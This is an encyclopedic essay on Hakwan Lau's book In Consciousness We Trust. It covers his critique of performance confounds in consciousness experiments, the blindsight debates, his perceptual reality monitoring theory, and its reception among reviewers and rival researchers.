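# Hakwan Lau's In Consciousness We Trust (2022): its argument and its reception

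## The book and its case against most consciousness experiments

*In Consciousness We Trust: The Cognitive Neuroscience of Subjective Experience* is an academic monograph by the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau. Oxford University Press published it in 2022, and it is free to read. The book is about subjective experience, meaning what it is like for someone to see, hear or feel something. Lau asks how a laboratory could study that, argues that most laboratories so far have studied something else, and offers his own theory. He grew up in Hong Kong, studied philosophy and cognitive science there, and received his doctorate from Oxford in 2005. He then held posts at Columbia University, the University of California, Los Angeles, and the RIKEN Center for Brain Science in Japan. The Transmitter's *Hakwan Lau* now lists him as co-director of a brain-imaging centre at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea.

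Roughly the first half of the nine-chapter book deals with what experiments can and cannot establish. Lau states his own position only in chapter 6, "A Centrist Manifesto", and does not present his theory until chapter 7. The philosopher Richard Brown, to whom he sent the book, found this order odd. In the Brain Inspired podcast interview *BI 128 Hakwan Lau* (2022), Lau explained the order by saying that theorising is an indulgence that has not served the field well, and that researchers should put far more weight on experiments.

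Lau wrote for researchers, from graduate students upwards, against the advice of people who told him nobody would read such a book. The title plays on a slogan he once saw at the House of Blues, "In Blues We Trust", and has two meanings that he left readers to work out. The first comes from the theory that people tend to believe whatever they consciously experience, so their other beliefs rest on experience. The second is that it sounds like a political slogan, because the book is a manifesto as well as a memoir. The memoir includes Lau's own mistakes. In *Hakwan Lau's In Consciousness We Trust*, a review for the BJPS Review of Books, Ian Phillips and Simon Brown (2022) praise its candour about flawed studies and failed replications.

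Lau sorts the field into two camps. In a global theory, a content is conscious when it becomes available to many cognitive systems at once, such as attention, memory, planning and speech, usually through long-range connections in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. In a local theory, certain activity in the sensory areas is enough for conscious perception, and activity further forward in the brain supports thinking or talking about the experience. Lau admits that these descriptions are near-caricatures, but uses them as reference points. His own view derives from a third family, the higher-order theories, in which a mental state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state.

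### Three confounds

Researchers who look for the neural correlates of consciousness, the least brain activity sufficient for a given experience, mostly compare trials where a person sees a stimulus with trials where the person does not. They attribute the difference in brain activity to experience. To get both outcomes from nearly the same display, they may flash a picture and follow it with a masking pattern, or dim it until people see it only some of the time. The inference works if the trials differ in experience and in nothing else that could alter the recorded activity. Any other difference that could explain the result is a confound.

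The most obvious confound is the stimulus. If the experimenter makes a shape visible by making it brighter, the extra brain activity may be a response to brightness. Reporting is another confound. If people press a button only when they see something, the scanner may pick up the button press and the decision behind it. Lau thinks researchers know about both problems and handle them tolerably well, but have neglected task-performance capacity, which is how well a person could do tasks about the stimulus, whether or not anyone sets one. Someone who consciously sees a picture can also identify it, remember it and notice changes in it better than someone who does not.

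Binocular rivalry shows why the last clause of that definition matters. An experimenter shows a picture of a dog to one eye and a cat to the other. Instead of a blend, the viewer sees one animal and then the other, while the display stays the same. This avoids the stimulus confound. When Lau first raised the problem of capacity, colleagues answered that rivalry avoided that too, since viewers can simply watch without performing a task. Lau replied in the Brain Inspired interview that this confuses capacity with performance. Experiments have confirmed that while viewers see the cat, they are much better at detecting a subtle change in it than in the dog. That difference in capacity is still there when they have no task to perform.

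Researchers also can't fix the problem afterwards by analysing only the trials on which people answered correctly. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco explain in *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds* that this makes accuracy 100% in both conditions, but the amount of processing still differs, because some of the correct answers on "unseen" trials are lucky guesses made with little or no processing of the stimulus.

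### The argument for matching performance

Put in order, Lau's reasoning goes like this:

1. To isolate the brain activity specific to experience, researchers must compare conditions that differ in experience while everything separable from experience stays the same.
2. In almost every existing comparison, people in the conscious condition also have greater capacity to use the stimulus.
3. Differences in capacity have neural causes and effects of their own.
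4. Capacity is separable from experience: one can vary while the other stays put.

The usual comparisons therefore cannot separate experience from good information processing, and an informative experiment must compare conditions in which people perform equally well but differ in awareness. When asked how much of the empirical literature the field should throw away, Lau said most of it, then softened this to say that researchers should read most of it far more sceptically. He also suspects that the confound has shaped theories of consciousness. Researchers keep concluding that conscious processing is stronger, more global or more integrated than unconscious processing, and he points out that the same description would fit a brain working efficiently.

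Morales and colleagues use signal detection theory, the standard mathematical model of decisions about noisy stimuli, to explain how an experimenter could produce equal performance with unequal awareness. Suppose an observer must tell lines that tilt left from lines that tilt right. Each line produces evidence, a number that varies from trial to trial around an average of −1 for left and +1 for right, with a standard deviation of 1. The observer answers "right" whenever the number exceeds 0, and feels confident only when it is above 2 or below −2. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, so here d′ = 2. If the averages double to −2 and +2 and the standard deviation doubles to 2, sensitivity is still 2, and the observer is still right about 84% of the time. But the evidence is now strong enough for the observer to feel confident on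 about 52% of trials, up from 16%.

Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau built real displays on this principle in 2015. Observers judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting. Two versions had the same share of dots moving together, but one contained more dots overall. Observers were equally accurate with both and more confident with the denser one. Researchers use confidence as a stand-in for experience because people who see something clearly tend to be surer of their answers, but the two are not quite the same, and the substitution remains open to challenge.

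### The 2006 masking experiment

Lau and Richard Passingham, his doctoral supervisor at Oxford, made the best-known attempt to put the argument into practice. In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* (2006), they briefly showed volunteers a white square or diamond on a black screen, then a mask that traced the target's outline. On each trial, the volunteers reported whether the target was a square or a diamond and whether they had seen it or guessed.

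Lau and Passingham varied the delay between the start of the target and the start of the mask. Masks of this type reduce accuracy most at intermediate delays, so accuracy follows a U-shaped curve as the delay grows, and two different delays can give the same accuracy. Accuracy was about equal at 33 and 100 milliseconds, but at 33 milliseconds people more often said they had only guessed. Lau and Passingham called this relative blindsight, after the neurological condition in which patients make good guesses about things they deny seeing.

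Lau and Passingham also scanned the volunteers' brains. MindBlog's *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (2006) reprints parts of the paper, including these results. When they compared correct with incorrect trials, activity differed across large parts of the frontal, parietal and temporal cortex. When they compared the long delay with the short one, which had equal accuracy, only the middle of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain, showed a difference. Parietal activity did not differ even at lenient statistical thresholds. If the result is right, activity in much of the broad network that earlier studies had tied to consciousness may reflect people doing the task well.

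The behavioural effect, at least, has appeared in more than one laboratory. FORRT's *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one successful replication, by Maniscalco and Lau in 2016. Critics have also reproduced the effect. In *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, Jannati and Di Lollo (2012) ran the procedure on 30 students and found matching accuracy at 35 and 105 milliseconds, with significantly fewer reports of seeing at the shorter delay.

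Jannati and Di Lollo explained the result differently. At the short delay, the visual system fuses target and mask into one image, in which four small black triangles reveal the target's shape. At the long delay, people see the shape itself. Students who infer a diamond from a few triangles might hesitate to say they saw one. So Jannati and Di Lollo gave 22 new observers a task that offered the same cue at every delay. The observers had to decide whether a dot was missing from the left or the right column of a small array. Accuracy was equal within two pairs of delays, and so was awareness. This is a problem for the 2006 study, although the task was new and a test of 22 people cannot rule out a small difference. Lau's group replies that it has since found relative blindsight using stimuli with better-matched cues.

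Balsdon and Azzopardi, in *Absolute and relative blindsight* (2015), raised the more general worry that people might differ only in how readily they say "seen". In their replication, the effect disappeared when they used a task less prone to bias, when they moved the cut-off for "seen", and when they measured both performance and awareness with statistics designed to remove bias. Peters, Ro and Lau, in *Who's afraid of response bias?* (2016), replied with a comparison. Suppose Americans are on average heavier than people in Hong Kong. Anyone who sets the cut-off for "overweight" at 50 pounds, or at 600, will find no difference between the two populations, even though the difference exists. Balsdon and Azzopardi had lost the effect at their most liberal cut-off, which counted anything above the lowest rating on a four-point scale as seen.

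The bias-free measures are harder to dismiss than the extreme cut-off. An observer's criterion is the signal strength above which they count a stimulus as present, and the two sides disagree about what it represents. Peters and colleagues hold that many real effects depend on the criterion, so a statistic that removes it may also remove what is being studied. They may be right, but then the "seen or guessed" answers alone cannot distinguish a change in what people experience from a change in what they are willing to claim.

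In the same reply, Lau acknowledged that he had not monitored the timing of the stimuli carefully in 2006. He added that his laboratory had given up this line of work, mainly because the effect was small, though replicable, and better methods were available. Morales and colleagues, who support performance matching, describe limits that apply to the better methods as well. People who are equally accurate at telling squares from diamonds in two conditions may not be equally accurate at other tasks. The conditions must also still differ in some way, or awareness would not differ between them. In most such studies, people report middling awareness in both conditions, so the results are more informative about how clear an experience is than about whether there is one. Morales and colleagues propose combining experiments with different confounds and looking for the activity common to all of them.

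### Is blindsight unconscious?

This argument assumes that capacity and experience are separable. Some of Lau's colleagues disagree, saying that being conscious of information just is being able to process it. On that view, matching performance makes no sense, because it removes the very difference the experiment is meant to study. Phillips and Brown draw a comparison with fame, where nobody comparing two celebrities would treat how often strangers recognise them as a confound. Morales and colleagues fairly present a milder objection available to a global theorist, that awareness may contribute to good performance without being identical to it. If so, equalising performance removes part of consciousness along with the confound.

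Lau's answer is blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex deny seeing stimuli in part of the visual field, yet when asked to guess between two options they can be right 80% of the time or more. If the patients are correct about their own experience, here is the tall man with short bones, and a single genuine case would be enough. (On Lau's theory the patient has a strong sensory signal that a monitoring mechanism has mistaken for noise.)

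Lau relies on two studies of a patient known as GY. In a 2008 study, Persaud and Cowey asked GY to name the interval in which a stimulus had not appeared. When the stimulus was in his blind field, he wrongly chose the interval in which it had appeared, and did so more often than chance would predict, as if he could use the information but not control it. In a 2011 study, Persaud, Lau and colleagues adjusted the stimuli until GY performed equally well in his blind and sighted fields. His bets still tracked his accuracy less well in the blind field, and frontal and parietal areas of his brain responded more strongly to stimuli in the sighted field.

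Ian Phillips, the co-author of the review, is also Lau's main opponent on this question. In a 2021 article in *Psychological Review*, Phillips argued that blindsight is severely degraded conscious vision. On his account, the patients see something faint and odd, but cautiously say "no" when the only choices are "yes" and "no". He limited the claim to deliberate guesses and did not extend it to eye reflexes. Phillips and Brown note that Lau accepts that caution and weak awareness undermine most demonstrations of unconscious perception in healthy people, and they find it unclear why he exempts GY.

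Lau and the philosopher Matthias Michel answered in the same journal that year, and Phillips replied again. Lau's side argues that if the residual experience is only a vague feeling that something happened, it can't explain how a patient correctly guesses which way a line tilts, because it contains no information about tilt. Phillips had cited a 2016 study by Mazzi and colleagues, in which a patient reported some awareness once the scale allowed for it. But that patient was at chance on four of the five tasks and still reported awareness more than half the time, which fits badly with the idea that awareness and performance increase and decrease together.

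Evidence since then has shifted towards Phillips's view without settling the matter. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) reports that blindsight seems to vanish when researchers replace the yes-or-no question with a four-step scale from no experience to clear experience. It also reports that several claims of unconscious perception have failed to replicate under measures that allow for partial awareness, though it does not rule out blindsight.

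Lau's own work suggests the same for healthy people. In a 2015 experiment that *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* (2024) describes, Megan Peters and Lau hid a tilted pattern among masks in one of two intervals. They asked observers to judge the tilt in both intervals and bet on their answers. Observers became able to judge the tilt and willing to bet on it at about the same signal strength, so there was no sign of accurate guessing without awareness.

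Lau could concede some of this. His argument requires equal performance with unequal experience, and GY's two visual fields could provide that even if he dimly sees something in the blind one. The argument would fail if the two fields felt the same at matched performance and only GY's willingness to report seeing something differed. Phillips's claim that the vision is "degraded" does not obviously imply this. The demand for matched performance therefore looks safer than the unqualified claim that blindsight is unconscious, or than any estimate of how much of the literature must be discarded.

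### Stardom, donors and pseudoscience

Lau thinks honest error only partly explains the state of the literature. In the book he complains of a preoccupation with "personal glory and stardom" and of dependence on "a few wealthy private donors", and he ends by calling reform of the field's politics "the Truly Hard Problem of consciousness". In the Brain Inspired interview he described researchers who treat their theories as personal monuments, and others who test those theories in a spirit close to idolatry. He said criticism makes so little difference because outsiders told consciousness researchers for decades that their work was hopeless, so the people who stayed were the ones best at ignoring criticism. He added that philosophers will attack a friend's position and go for a beer afterwards, whereas scientists remember the attack when someone's funding is at stake.

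Phillips and Brown doubt that sociology explains this much. If nobody can say whether capacity is a confound or a part of consciousness, the obstacle may be intellectual, in which case better conduct and public grants would not remove it.

In the book, Lau already wanted integrated information theory kept out of the scientific mainstream. The theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts integrate information. In September 2023, Lau joined more than a hundred researchers in an open letter that called it pseudoscience. The group made a longer case in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, arguing that the theory's core claims can't be tested even in principle, and Tononi and other defenders replied in the same journal. The open letter made headlines, so it was a slightly odd choice for someone who wants fewer headlines and more experiments,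 but it is consistent with Lau's view that the field does not correct itself quietly.

Lau has given the title "The End of Consciousness" to both a preprint and a lecture at the University of California, Santa Barbara, on 23 May 2024. The lecture's abstract, in SAGE Center's *The End of Consciousness* (2024), begins with the observation that a science people once ridiculed has grown substantially.

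The host of the Brain Science podcast highly recommends the book in *Excerpt from BS 196 with Hakwan Lau*, but objects that a credible theory must include the body and the emotions. Phillips and Brown call the book a must-read and its catalogue of confounds extremely valuable. But they think Lau's division of theories into two camps leaves out too much, in particular biological theories that start from how simple animals regulate their bodies and place consciousness in circuits outside the cortex. They regard the theory he presents in chapter 7 as a promising sketch and a roadmap for further work, with little detail so far about the computations involved or the neurons that would carry them out.

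## Perceptual reality monitoring, the book's theory of conscious perception

Lau arrives at his own theory by criticizing global and local theories. He thinks global theories tie experience to more brain activity than it needs, and local theories tie it to too little.

### What Lau holds against each camp

According to global theories, every conscious experience should involve extensive activity across the frontal and parietal cortex. Lau agrees that frontal activity is critical, but thinks experiments have found only a modest amount of it. The 2006 masking experiment fits his view, since only one frontal region distinguished the two conditions when accuracy was equal.

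Lau also thinks that much of the processing a global theory reserves for conscious contents happens without awareness. He cites studies reporting that stimuli people deny seeing can still prepare them for a particular task, engage the control processes that hold back an action, and remain in working memory. He concedes that these studies do not rule out weak awareness, and that some collected too little data to do so.

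Two of his other examples are less familiar. People with aphantasia, who report having no visual imagery, can do well on working-memory tasks that others seem to solve by picturing things. Phillips and Brown answer that these people may be using some conscious representation other than a picture, such as a sense of where things were. The second example is decoded neurofeedback, a technique Lau helped develop. A scanner monitors the brain for the pattern of activity that a snake, say, would normally evoke, and the person gets a reward whenever the pattern appears. The person sees no snake, isn't thinking of snakes and doesn't know what the pattern represents, yet later reacts less strongly to a picture of a snake. The result is striking, but the technique is young, and a global theorist could reply that a weaker fear response is very different from planning or reasoning.

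Lau mainly objects to local theories because activity in early sensory areas often fails to match experience. In binocular rivalry, he says, those areas respond equally strongly to the dog and the cat while the viewer sees only one of them, and researchers have to look in the prefrontal cortex for activity that follows the experience. Attention constantly raises and lowers sensory activity, yet the scene looks stable. Some blindsight patients consciously experience motion without a primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes.

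Phillips and Brown reply that this damages only theories on which experience mirrors whatever activity occurs in the primary visual cortex. Local theorists can point to other visual areas, or to one kind of activity within them. Victor Lamme, for instance, ties consciousness to recurrent activity, in which later areas send signals back to earlier ones, so the first sweep of signals through the same areas can remain unconscious. The reply works, but anyone who says that only some sensory activity is conscious has to explain what is special about that activity, and Lau's theory is an attempt to do that.

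Lau also objects to local theories on philosophical grounds. He is a functionalist, meaning he thinks that what a system does with information, rather than what it is made of, determines whether it has a mind. He assumes local theorists must disagree. In the Brain Inspired interview, he mentioned people who would accept that a visual cortex kept alive in a dish could experience red with nothing downstream to use its output. But Phillips and Brown point out that a local theorist can also be a functionalist, by saying that the processing in sensory areas is what matters, whatever carries it out.

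### How the brain might sort its own signals

Perceptual reality monitoring, or PRM, is the theory that a perception is conscious when an automatic mechanism marks its sensory signal as reflecting the world now. Lau calls the mechanism the discriminator and places it in the prefrontal cortex. Neurons that respond to red also fire when nothing red is present, as when a person imagines, remembers or expects red, and sometimes at random. *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, by Lau's collaborator Michel, gives the fullest step-by-step account of PRM and notes that random firing can be as strong as the response to a real stimulus. If the brain treated every such signal as reflecting the world, people would see faces and red dots that weren't there.

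The discriminator does not receive everything. Some signals are too weak or too brief to reach it, and others come from cells with no direct connection to it, such as those that carry signals out of the retina. It has to sort the rest into real perception, imagery and noise, and Michel suggests that it combines several cues:

- **Strength relative to noise.** The discriminator compares current activity with the usual background level, which it must either measure or assume.
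- **Voluntary control.** A signal that changes when the person intends it to is more likely to be imagery. This can't decide the matter alone, because people also change what they see by moving their eyes.
- **Predictability.** Involuntary signals from inside the brain tend to be less predictable than signals from the world.

Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming (2022), in *Perceptual reality monitoring*, review how the brain might tell imagination from reality.

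None of this takes effort or thought. Lau wants to avoid the old complaint that higher-order theories make seeing red require sophisticated thought. He expects very young children to have a discriminator before they have a concept of self.

### The comparison with a generative adversarial network

Lau took the discriminator's name from machine learning. A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator makes fake pictures, of cats for example, and the discriminator classifies pictures as fakes or real photographs. Training adjusts the generator to produce fakes that the discriminator misclassifies, and adjusts the discriminator to make fewer errors, so both improve quickly.

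In *Is consciousness a battle between your beliefs and perceptions?*, an essay in Interalia Magazine, Lau explains how this arrangement might benefit a brain. A system that can predict what a cat looks like recognises cats more efficiently, but learning to make such predictions usually takes enormous amounts of time and data. Competition with a discriminator speeds up the learning. *The consciousness battle*, the version of the essay published by Big Think, adds that a brain that reuses its sensory machinery to think about things must also distinguish seeing them from thinking about them.

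The comparison answers some philosophers who had abandoned higher-order theories because they found it implausible that evolution would add a second mechanism just to monitor the first. Engineers with no interest in consciousness built something similar because it solved a practical problem. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (Gershman, 2019) also connects such networks with older experiments in which people confused imagery with perception. In the most famous, Perky asked people to describe objects while showing them dim pictures of those objects, and they thought they were imagining the pictures.

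The comparison is weaker as evidence about the brain. The engineer's discriminator is trained on pictures labelled real or fake, but nobody labels a brain's signals. Engineers also commonly discard the discriminator once the generator is good enough, whereas Lau's theory requires one that keeps working for as long as someone is conscious.

### A pointer, a verdict and a stubborn belief

Michel proposes that when the discriminator classifies a signal for a red dot as real, it produces something like a pointer to the information in that signal, rather than a copy of it. In programming, a pointer is a symbol that gives the address where information is stored. If a computer keeps today's date at address 100, a pointer to 100 refers to the date without containing it. The discriminator's output combines such a pointer with a classification, which Michel puts into words as "101 reflects the world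 as it is right now" or "101 is internally generated", where 101 is the address of the sensory information.

The signal in the visual cortex is a first-order representation because it stands for something in the world, while the discriminator's output is higher-order because it is about that signal. The system that forms beliefs follows the pointer to the signal, and the person then has a strong tendency to believe that a red dot is there. Being told otherwise doesn't remove the tendency. Someone who knows how a magic trick works still sees the coin vanish, and people can feel pain in a limb they no longer have. If the discriminator produces no pointer, the signal may still guide a guess or a movement, but the person is not aware of seeing anything.

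PRM is centrist because it accepts part of each camp's view. The detail of an experience stays in sensory areas, as in a local theory, but those areas aren't enough by themselves. The frontal contribution can be small, because a pointer and a verdict contain far less information than a scene. Attention, memory and speech usually use the marked signal afterwards, but the experience doesn't depend on this. Closer To Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory* quotes the book's description of consciousness as "the mechanistic interface right between perception and cognition".

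### Blindsight and its opposite

Lau suggested in 2008, and again with Ko in 2012, that blindsight occurs because the discriminator relies on out-of-date assumptions. Suppose, for illustration, that before a lesion, activity at one spot in the visual system averages 10 units when there is no stimulus and 20 when there is one, with a standard deviation of 5 in both cases. With a criterion of 15, the discriminator classifies about 84% of signals and 16% of noise as signal.

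After the lesion, noise averages 4, the signal averages 8 and the standard deviation is 2.5. If the criterion is still 15, the average signal falls 2.8 standard deviations short of it and only about 0.3% of signals pass, so the patient reports seeing nothing. But most of the information has survived. If an experimenter asks which of two moments contained the stimulus, the patient's brain can choose the one that produced more activity. The difference in activity between the two moments averages 4, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so this guess is right about 87% of the time, compared with 92% before the lesion.

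If the discriminator lowered its criterion to 6, halfway between the new averages, about 79% of signals would pass. On this account, then, a patient could regain conscious sight without any repair to the visual cortex. The account also has to explain why the discriminator has not made that adjustment in patients who have lived with their lesions for years.

In peripheral vision, people make the opposite error. They report stimuli that were not present and are more confident than they should be, which Lau calls inflation. The discriminator may be set as if the edge of the visual field were less noisy than it is. In the same invented units, if peripheral noise averaged 10 but had a standard deviation of 8, about 27% of it would exceed a criterion of 15. Winter and Peters suggested in 2021 that the discriminator might instead be set for the wrong shape of noise distribution.

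Lau uses inflation to explain why people feel they see a whole detailed scene at once. Local theorists take this feeling as support for their view, because the brain seems to broadcast only a small part of what the sensory areas register. Global theorists tend to call the richness an illusion and cite experiments in which people miss large changes to a picture. Lau wants to take reports of richness seriously without treating them as infallible.

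Phillips and Brown find two claims in Lau's discussion. In one, experience of the periphery is poor, and people wrongly judge it to be rich because they apply a lenient criterion to unconscious signals. In the other, the discriminator itself has the lenient criterion, so weak signals become conscious and the experience is rich but unreliable. They prefer the second as a contribution to the debate, because it would explain how experience could be rich without relying on a local theory. It also fits better with PRM, where a perception becomes conscious by passing the discriminator's criterion. But false alarms and overconfidence would look the same on either reading, so the experiments on inflation can't show which is right.

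### Evidence for a discriminator

Michel cites several findings that link the prefrontal cortex to distinguishing perception from imagination and memory. The size of the paracingulate sulcus, a fold near the front of the brain, correlates with how well people tell imagined events from real ones, and its shape differs between patients with schizophrenia who hallucinate and those who don't. Seen and remembered items can produce similar activity in the visual cortex but different activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex. He also argues that thirty years of research have found prefrontal differences between conscious and unconscious perception, even when subjects don't have to report anything.

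Rafael Malach argued for the localist view in the same 2022 issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* as Michel's review of this evidence. Part of the dispute may not bear on PRM. If the prefrontal cortex holds only pointers, researchers should be able to tell from its activity whether someone is conscious of a stimulus, but not necessarily what the stimulus is. Lau's theory is therefore compatible with evidence that sensory areas carry the detail of an experience, but a well-powered experiment that found no prefrontal difference at all between seeing and not seeing would count against it.

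Other evidence comes from cases where the discriminator should make mistakes. When neurons in the visual cortex happen to be more excitable just before a stimulus, people report more things that aren't there, and rate what they see as clearer even when their accuracy is unchanged. Rahnev and colleagues added noise directly to the visual cortex in 2012 and found that people became less accurate and more confident, as they would if the discriminator didn't adjust for the added noise. Images that a device holds still on the retina usually fade from view. Michel's explanation is that nothing in the outside world follows the eyes so exactly, so the discriminator discards the signal. PRM explains all of these results neatly, but researchers had known about the fading images since the 1950s, so explaining them supports the theory less than predicting a new result would.

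### Faint stripes, real and imagined

The most direct recent test of the theory is Dijkstra and colleagues' *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (*Neuron*, 2025). In earlier behavioural work, *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023), Dijkstra and Fleming gave each participant a single trial, because people quickly learn that real stimuli are involved. They found that imagined and perceived signals mix, and that the strength of the mixture determines what people judge to be real.

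For the 2025 study, volunteers lay in a brain scanner and looked at a screen of static, which on half the trials also contained a faint pattern of diagonal stripes. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, they had to imagine stripes sloping left or right while deciding whether a pattern was really there. When they imagined the same pattern they were looking for, they more often said it was present, including when it was not. A real pattern that matched their mental image also made that image more vivid.

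Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain, reflected the combined strength of imagery and perception. Fluctuations in this activity predicted when people would confuse the two on individual trials. A frontal network encoded the yes-or-no judgement, and the anterior insula seemed to apply the threshold for it. In Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain*, Nadine Dijkstra says imagination alone generally doesn't produce enough activity to cross that threshold.

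In a comment in the same issue, *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, Nakamura and Lau (2025) describe the result as specific signals in the fusiform gyrus that higher brain regions monitor. This is very close to how Lau describes PRM. The experiment supports a mechanism of that general type, but it fits a rival higher-order model of Fleming's at least as well. In that model, the vividness of a representation is the main cue to whether it is real, so the brain needs no separate tag. The scans are also correlational. Dijkstra's team plans to stimulate the fusiform gyrus to see whether things then seem more or less real, though she says this is technically very difficult.

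Judging that stripes are present is also different from experiencing them. The volunteers answered a question about the screen, so the dispute over the criterion in the masking experiments applies here too. Confidence ratings don't settle that dispute. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) found that confidence shifted along with the errors that imagery caused, so people had little insight into the errors. An automatic discriminator would produce this result, but so would an ordinary decision based on a misleadingly strong signal.

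### Why evolution would favour one

Fleming and Michel have since developed an evolutionary version of the theory. They argue that conscious vision is too slow to guide rapid movements, and that it became useful when animals moved from water to land and could see much further. An animal that spots a distant predator has time to plan. Planning involves imagining what might happen, so the animal needs a way to tell what it imagines from what is actually around it. *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) similarly argues that the way imagination guides behaviour restricts how a brain can keep it separate from reality.

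Michel suggests in his chapter that the discriminator may also determine when the brain should stop gathering evidence and settle on one interpretation. On his account, the brain stops once a signal is reliable enough, so an unambiguous scene takes less time than an ambiguous one. This can't be the complete rule, because in thick fog the signal may never become reliable, and people still see something. The rule would also need a time limit or a way to settle for an uncertain interpretation.

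### How much of the theory is still missing

Besides the missing detail about neurons and computations, Phillips and Brown find it unclear what the discriminator tags. It might be the activity of single neurons, whole populations, one level of the visual system, or all the levels together. These options would lead to different experiments, so the theory is hard to test in detail until Lau chooses among them. Lau said on Brain Inspired that the details of his version are probably wrong and that he expects other researchers to build better ones.

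Mental imagery is hard for the theory to accommodate, even within vision. People consciously experience mental images, so a signal that doesn't count as perception can't always be dismissed as noise. Phillips and Brown ask whether one mechanism decides between noise, perception, memory and imagination, or whether the brain makes several similar decisions in different places. Smell is also difficult, because its brain areas lack the neat spatial layout that would make visual signals easy to address. Lau admits that research concentrates on vision largely for convenience. He said volunteers will click through a few thousand striped patches but want to leave after smelling 50 odours.

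Emotion and thought are harder still for the theory, since much of what happens in them is not sensory activity that a discriminator could check. Chapter 8 proposes a "narrative system" that builds on perceptions the discriminator has passed, and Lau connects it with the Marxist idea of false consciousness. But he doesn't explain in any detail what makes thinking about calculus feel different from thinking about cricket. If the two do feel different, and not just because of the accompanying images and inner speech, it is hard to say what the discriminator would be comparing with reality.

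## What the book says about the hard problem

PRM describes a mechanism that could make one sensory signal conscious and leave another unconscious. Someone could accept all of it and still ask why the mechanism's operation feels like anything. The philosopher David Chalmers called this the hard problem of consciousness. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Qualia* gives the example that the brain processes visual and auditory information, but why we also experience purple hues or shrill beeps is an open question. Chalmers contrasts the hard problem with the "easy" problems of explaining how the brain performs some function. These may take a century to solve, but researchers know what a solution would look like. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers counts discrimination and internal monitoring among the easy problems, which is awkward for Lau because his account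 relies on both.

Michel separates two questions that a theory of consciousness might answer. The "consciousness question" asks why some states are conscious while others aren't. The "quality question" asks why conscious states feel the way they do, for example why red looks the way it does. Michel calls PRM incomplete because it answers only the first. Neither question is quite the hard problem, because a researcher could know exactly which brain states are conscious, and what each one is like, without knowing why there is experience at all.

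Lau takes up the problem in his last chapter, "What of the Hard Problem". In a passage that the host of Brain Inspired read aloud to him, he admits that he once expected to write the book that solved it, and now thinks the idea was deluded. He hasn't given up on the problem, but the best he can offer for now is PRM extended with parts of a theory from philosophy. Earlier in the book, in a line quoted by Closer To Truth, he makes the bolder claim that this approach addresses the hard problem "better than prominent alternative views", which could be true even if it doesn't solve the problem.

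### Why red looks red

Lau borrows quality space theory, which he traces to the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars and, more recently, to Austen Clark and David Rosenthal. According to the theory, a red surface and a green one look different to a person because the person can tell them apart. Most people would explain it the other way around. A quality space is a map of possible experiences in which the distance between two experiences represents how easily someone can tell them apart.

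Suppose an experimenter changes the colour of a patch in the smallest steps an observer can detect. It takes 10 steps to get from red to orange and another 30 to get from orange to green. On this observer's map, red is 10 units from orange and 40 from green, which is why the observer says that red is more like orange than like green. No series of barely noticeable changes leads from a red patch to the sound of a flute, so the sound must be either extremely far away or on another map.

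Lau thinks that a complete list of how similar red is to every other possible experience would fully describe what seeing red is like. An experimenter can measure these similarities by testing what people can tell apart, without first knowing how anything feels, so the description isn't circular. The similarities can also differ between people. If someone with red-green colour blindness needs only 5 just-noticeable steps to get from red to green, red is more similar to green for that person than for most people and so, according to the theory, looks different.

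The theory suits Lau because it allows a state to have a quality without being conscious. Rosenthal argues in *Qualities and Consciousness* that if being conscious were built into mental qualities, introspection would be the final authority on them and nobody could give an informative account of what they are. He instead identifies them by their role in perception. Lau can therefore say that quality space determines what a perception would be like and PRM determines whether it is conscious.

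Lau's view has an odd consequence for a creature that evolved without ever seeing any colour but red. In the interview, he said he thought it would see only a flash of light, because its experience would have no colour dimension along which red could differ from anything else. He was less sure about a human whose only experience was red, because evolution has already equipped the human sensory cortex to distinguish colours. Lau accepts the consequence because he thinks seeing red includes seeing it as different from blue. A theory of consciousness that leaves this out, he said, risks explaining only why people can report things.

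The theory faces two difficulties even before the brain is considered. First, if a quality space were perfectly symmetrical, two experiences could swap places without changing any distance, so the list of similarities would not determine which was which. Human colour space is probably irregular enough to avoid this, but the theory needs every quality space to be that irregular. Second, Fleming and Shea point out in *Quality space computations for consciousness* (2024) that different kinds of experience seem to belong to separate spaces, since people struggle to make consistent comparisons between, say, the colour of one object and the size of another. If there is no fact about how far red is from a flute note, a list covering "every other possible experience" can't be completed. A list limited to colours might be enough for red, but then something else has to explain why colours as a group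 feel different from sounds.

### Getting similarity from addresses

Lau's own contribution is to connect quality space with the discriminator. If the discriminator marks signals by pointing to them, it must be able to address the activity in sensory areas. He thinks two features of the mammalian sensory cortex make those addresses unusually informative.

Coding there is sparse: any one content involves only a small share of the neurons. Seeing red doesn't involve the neurons for touch and sound, or most of the colour neurons, so an experience can be identified by roughly which neurons are active. Coding is also smooth, meaning that similar contents activate overlapping groups of neurons. Lau imagined one experience that involved neurons 57 to 78 and a very different one that involved neurons 120 to 238. To extend his example, if red activates neurons 57 to 78 and orange activates 65 to 86,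 they share 14 of their 22 neurons. Green, at 120 to 141, shares none with red. Anything that can use these ranges can work out that red is closer to orange than to green, without a separate record of how the colours compare.

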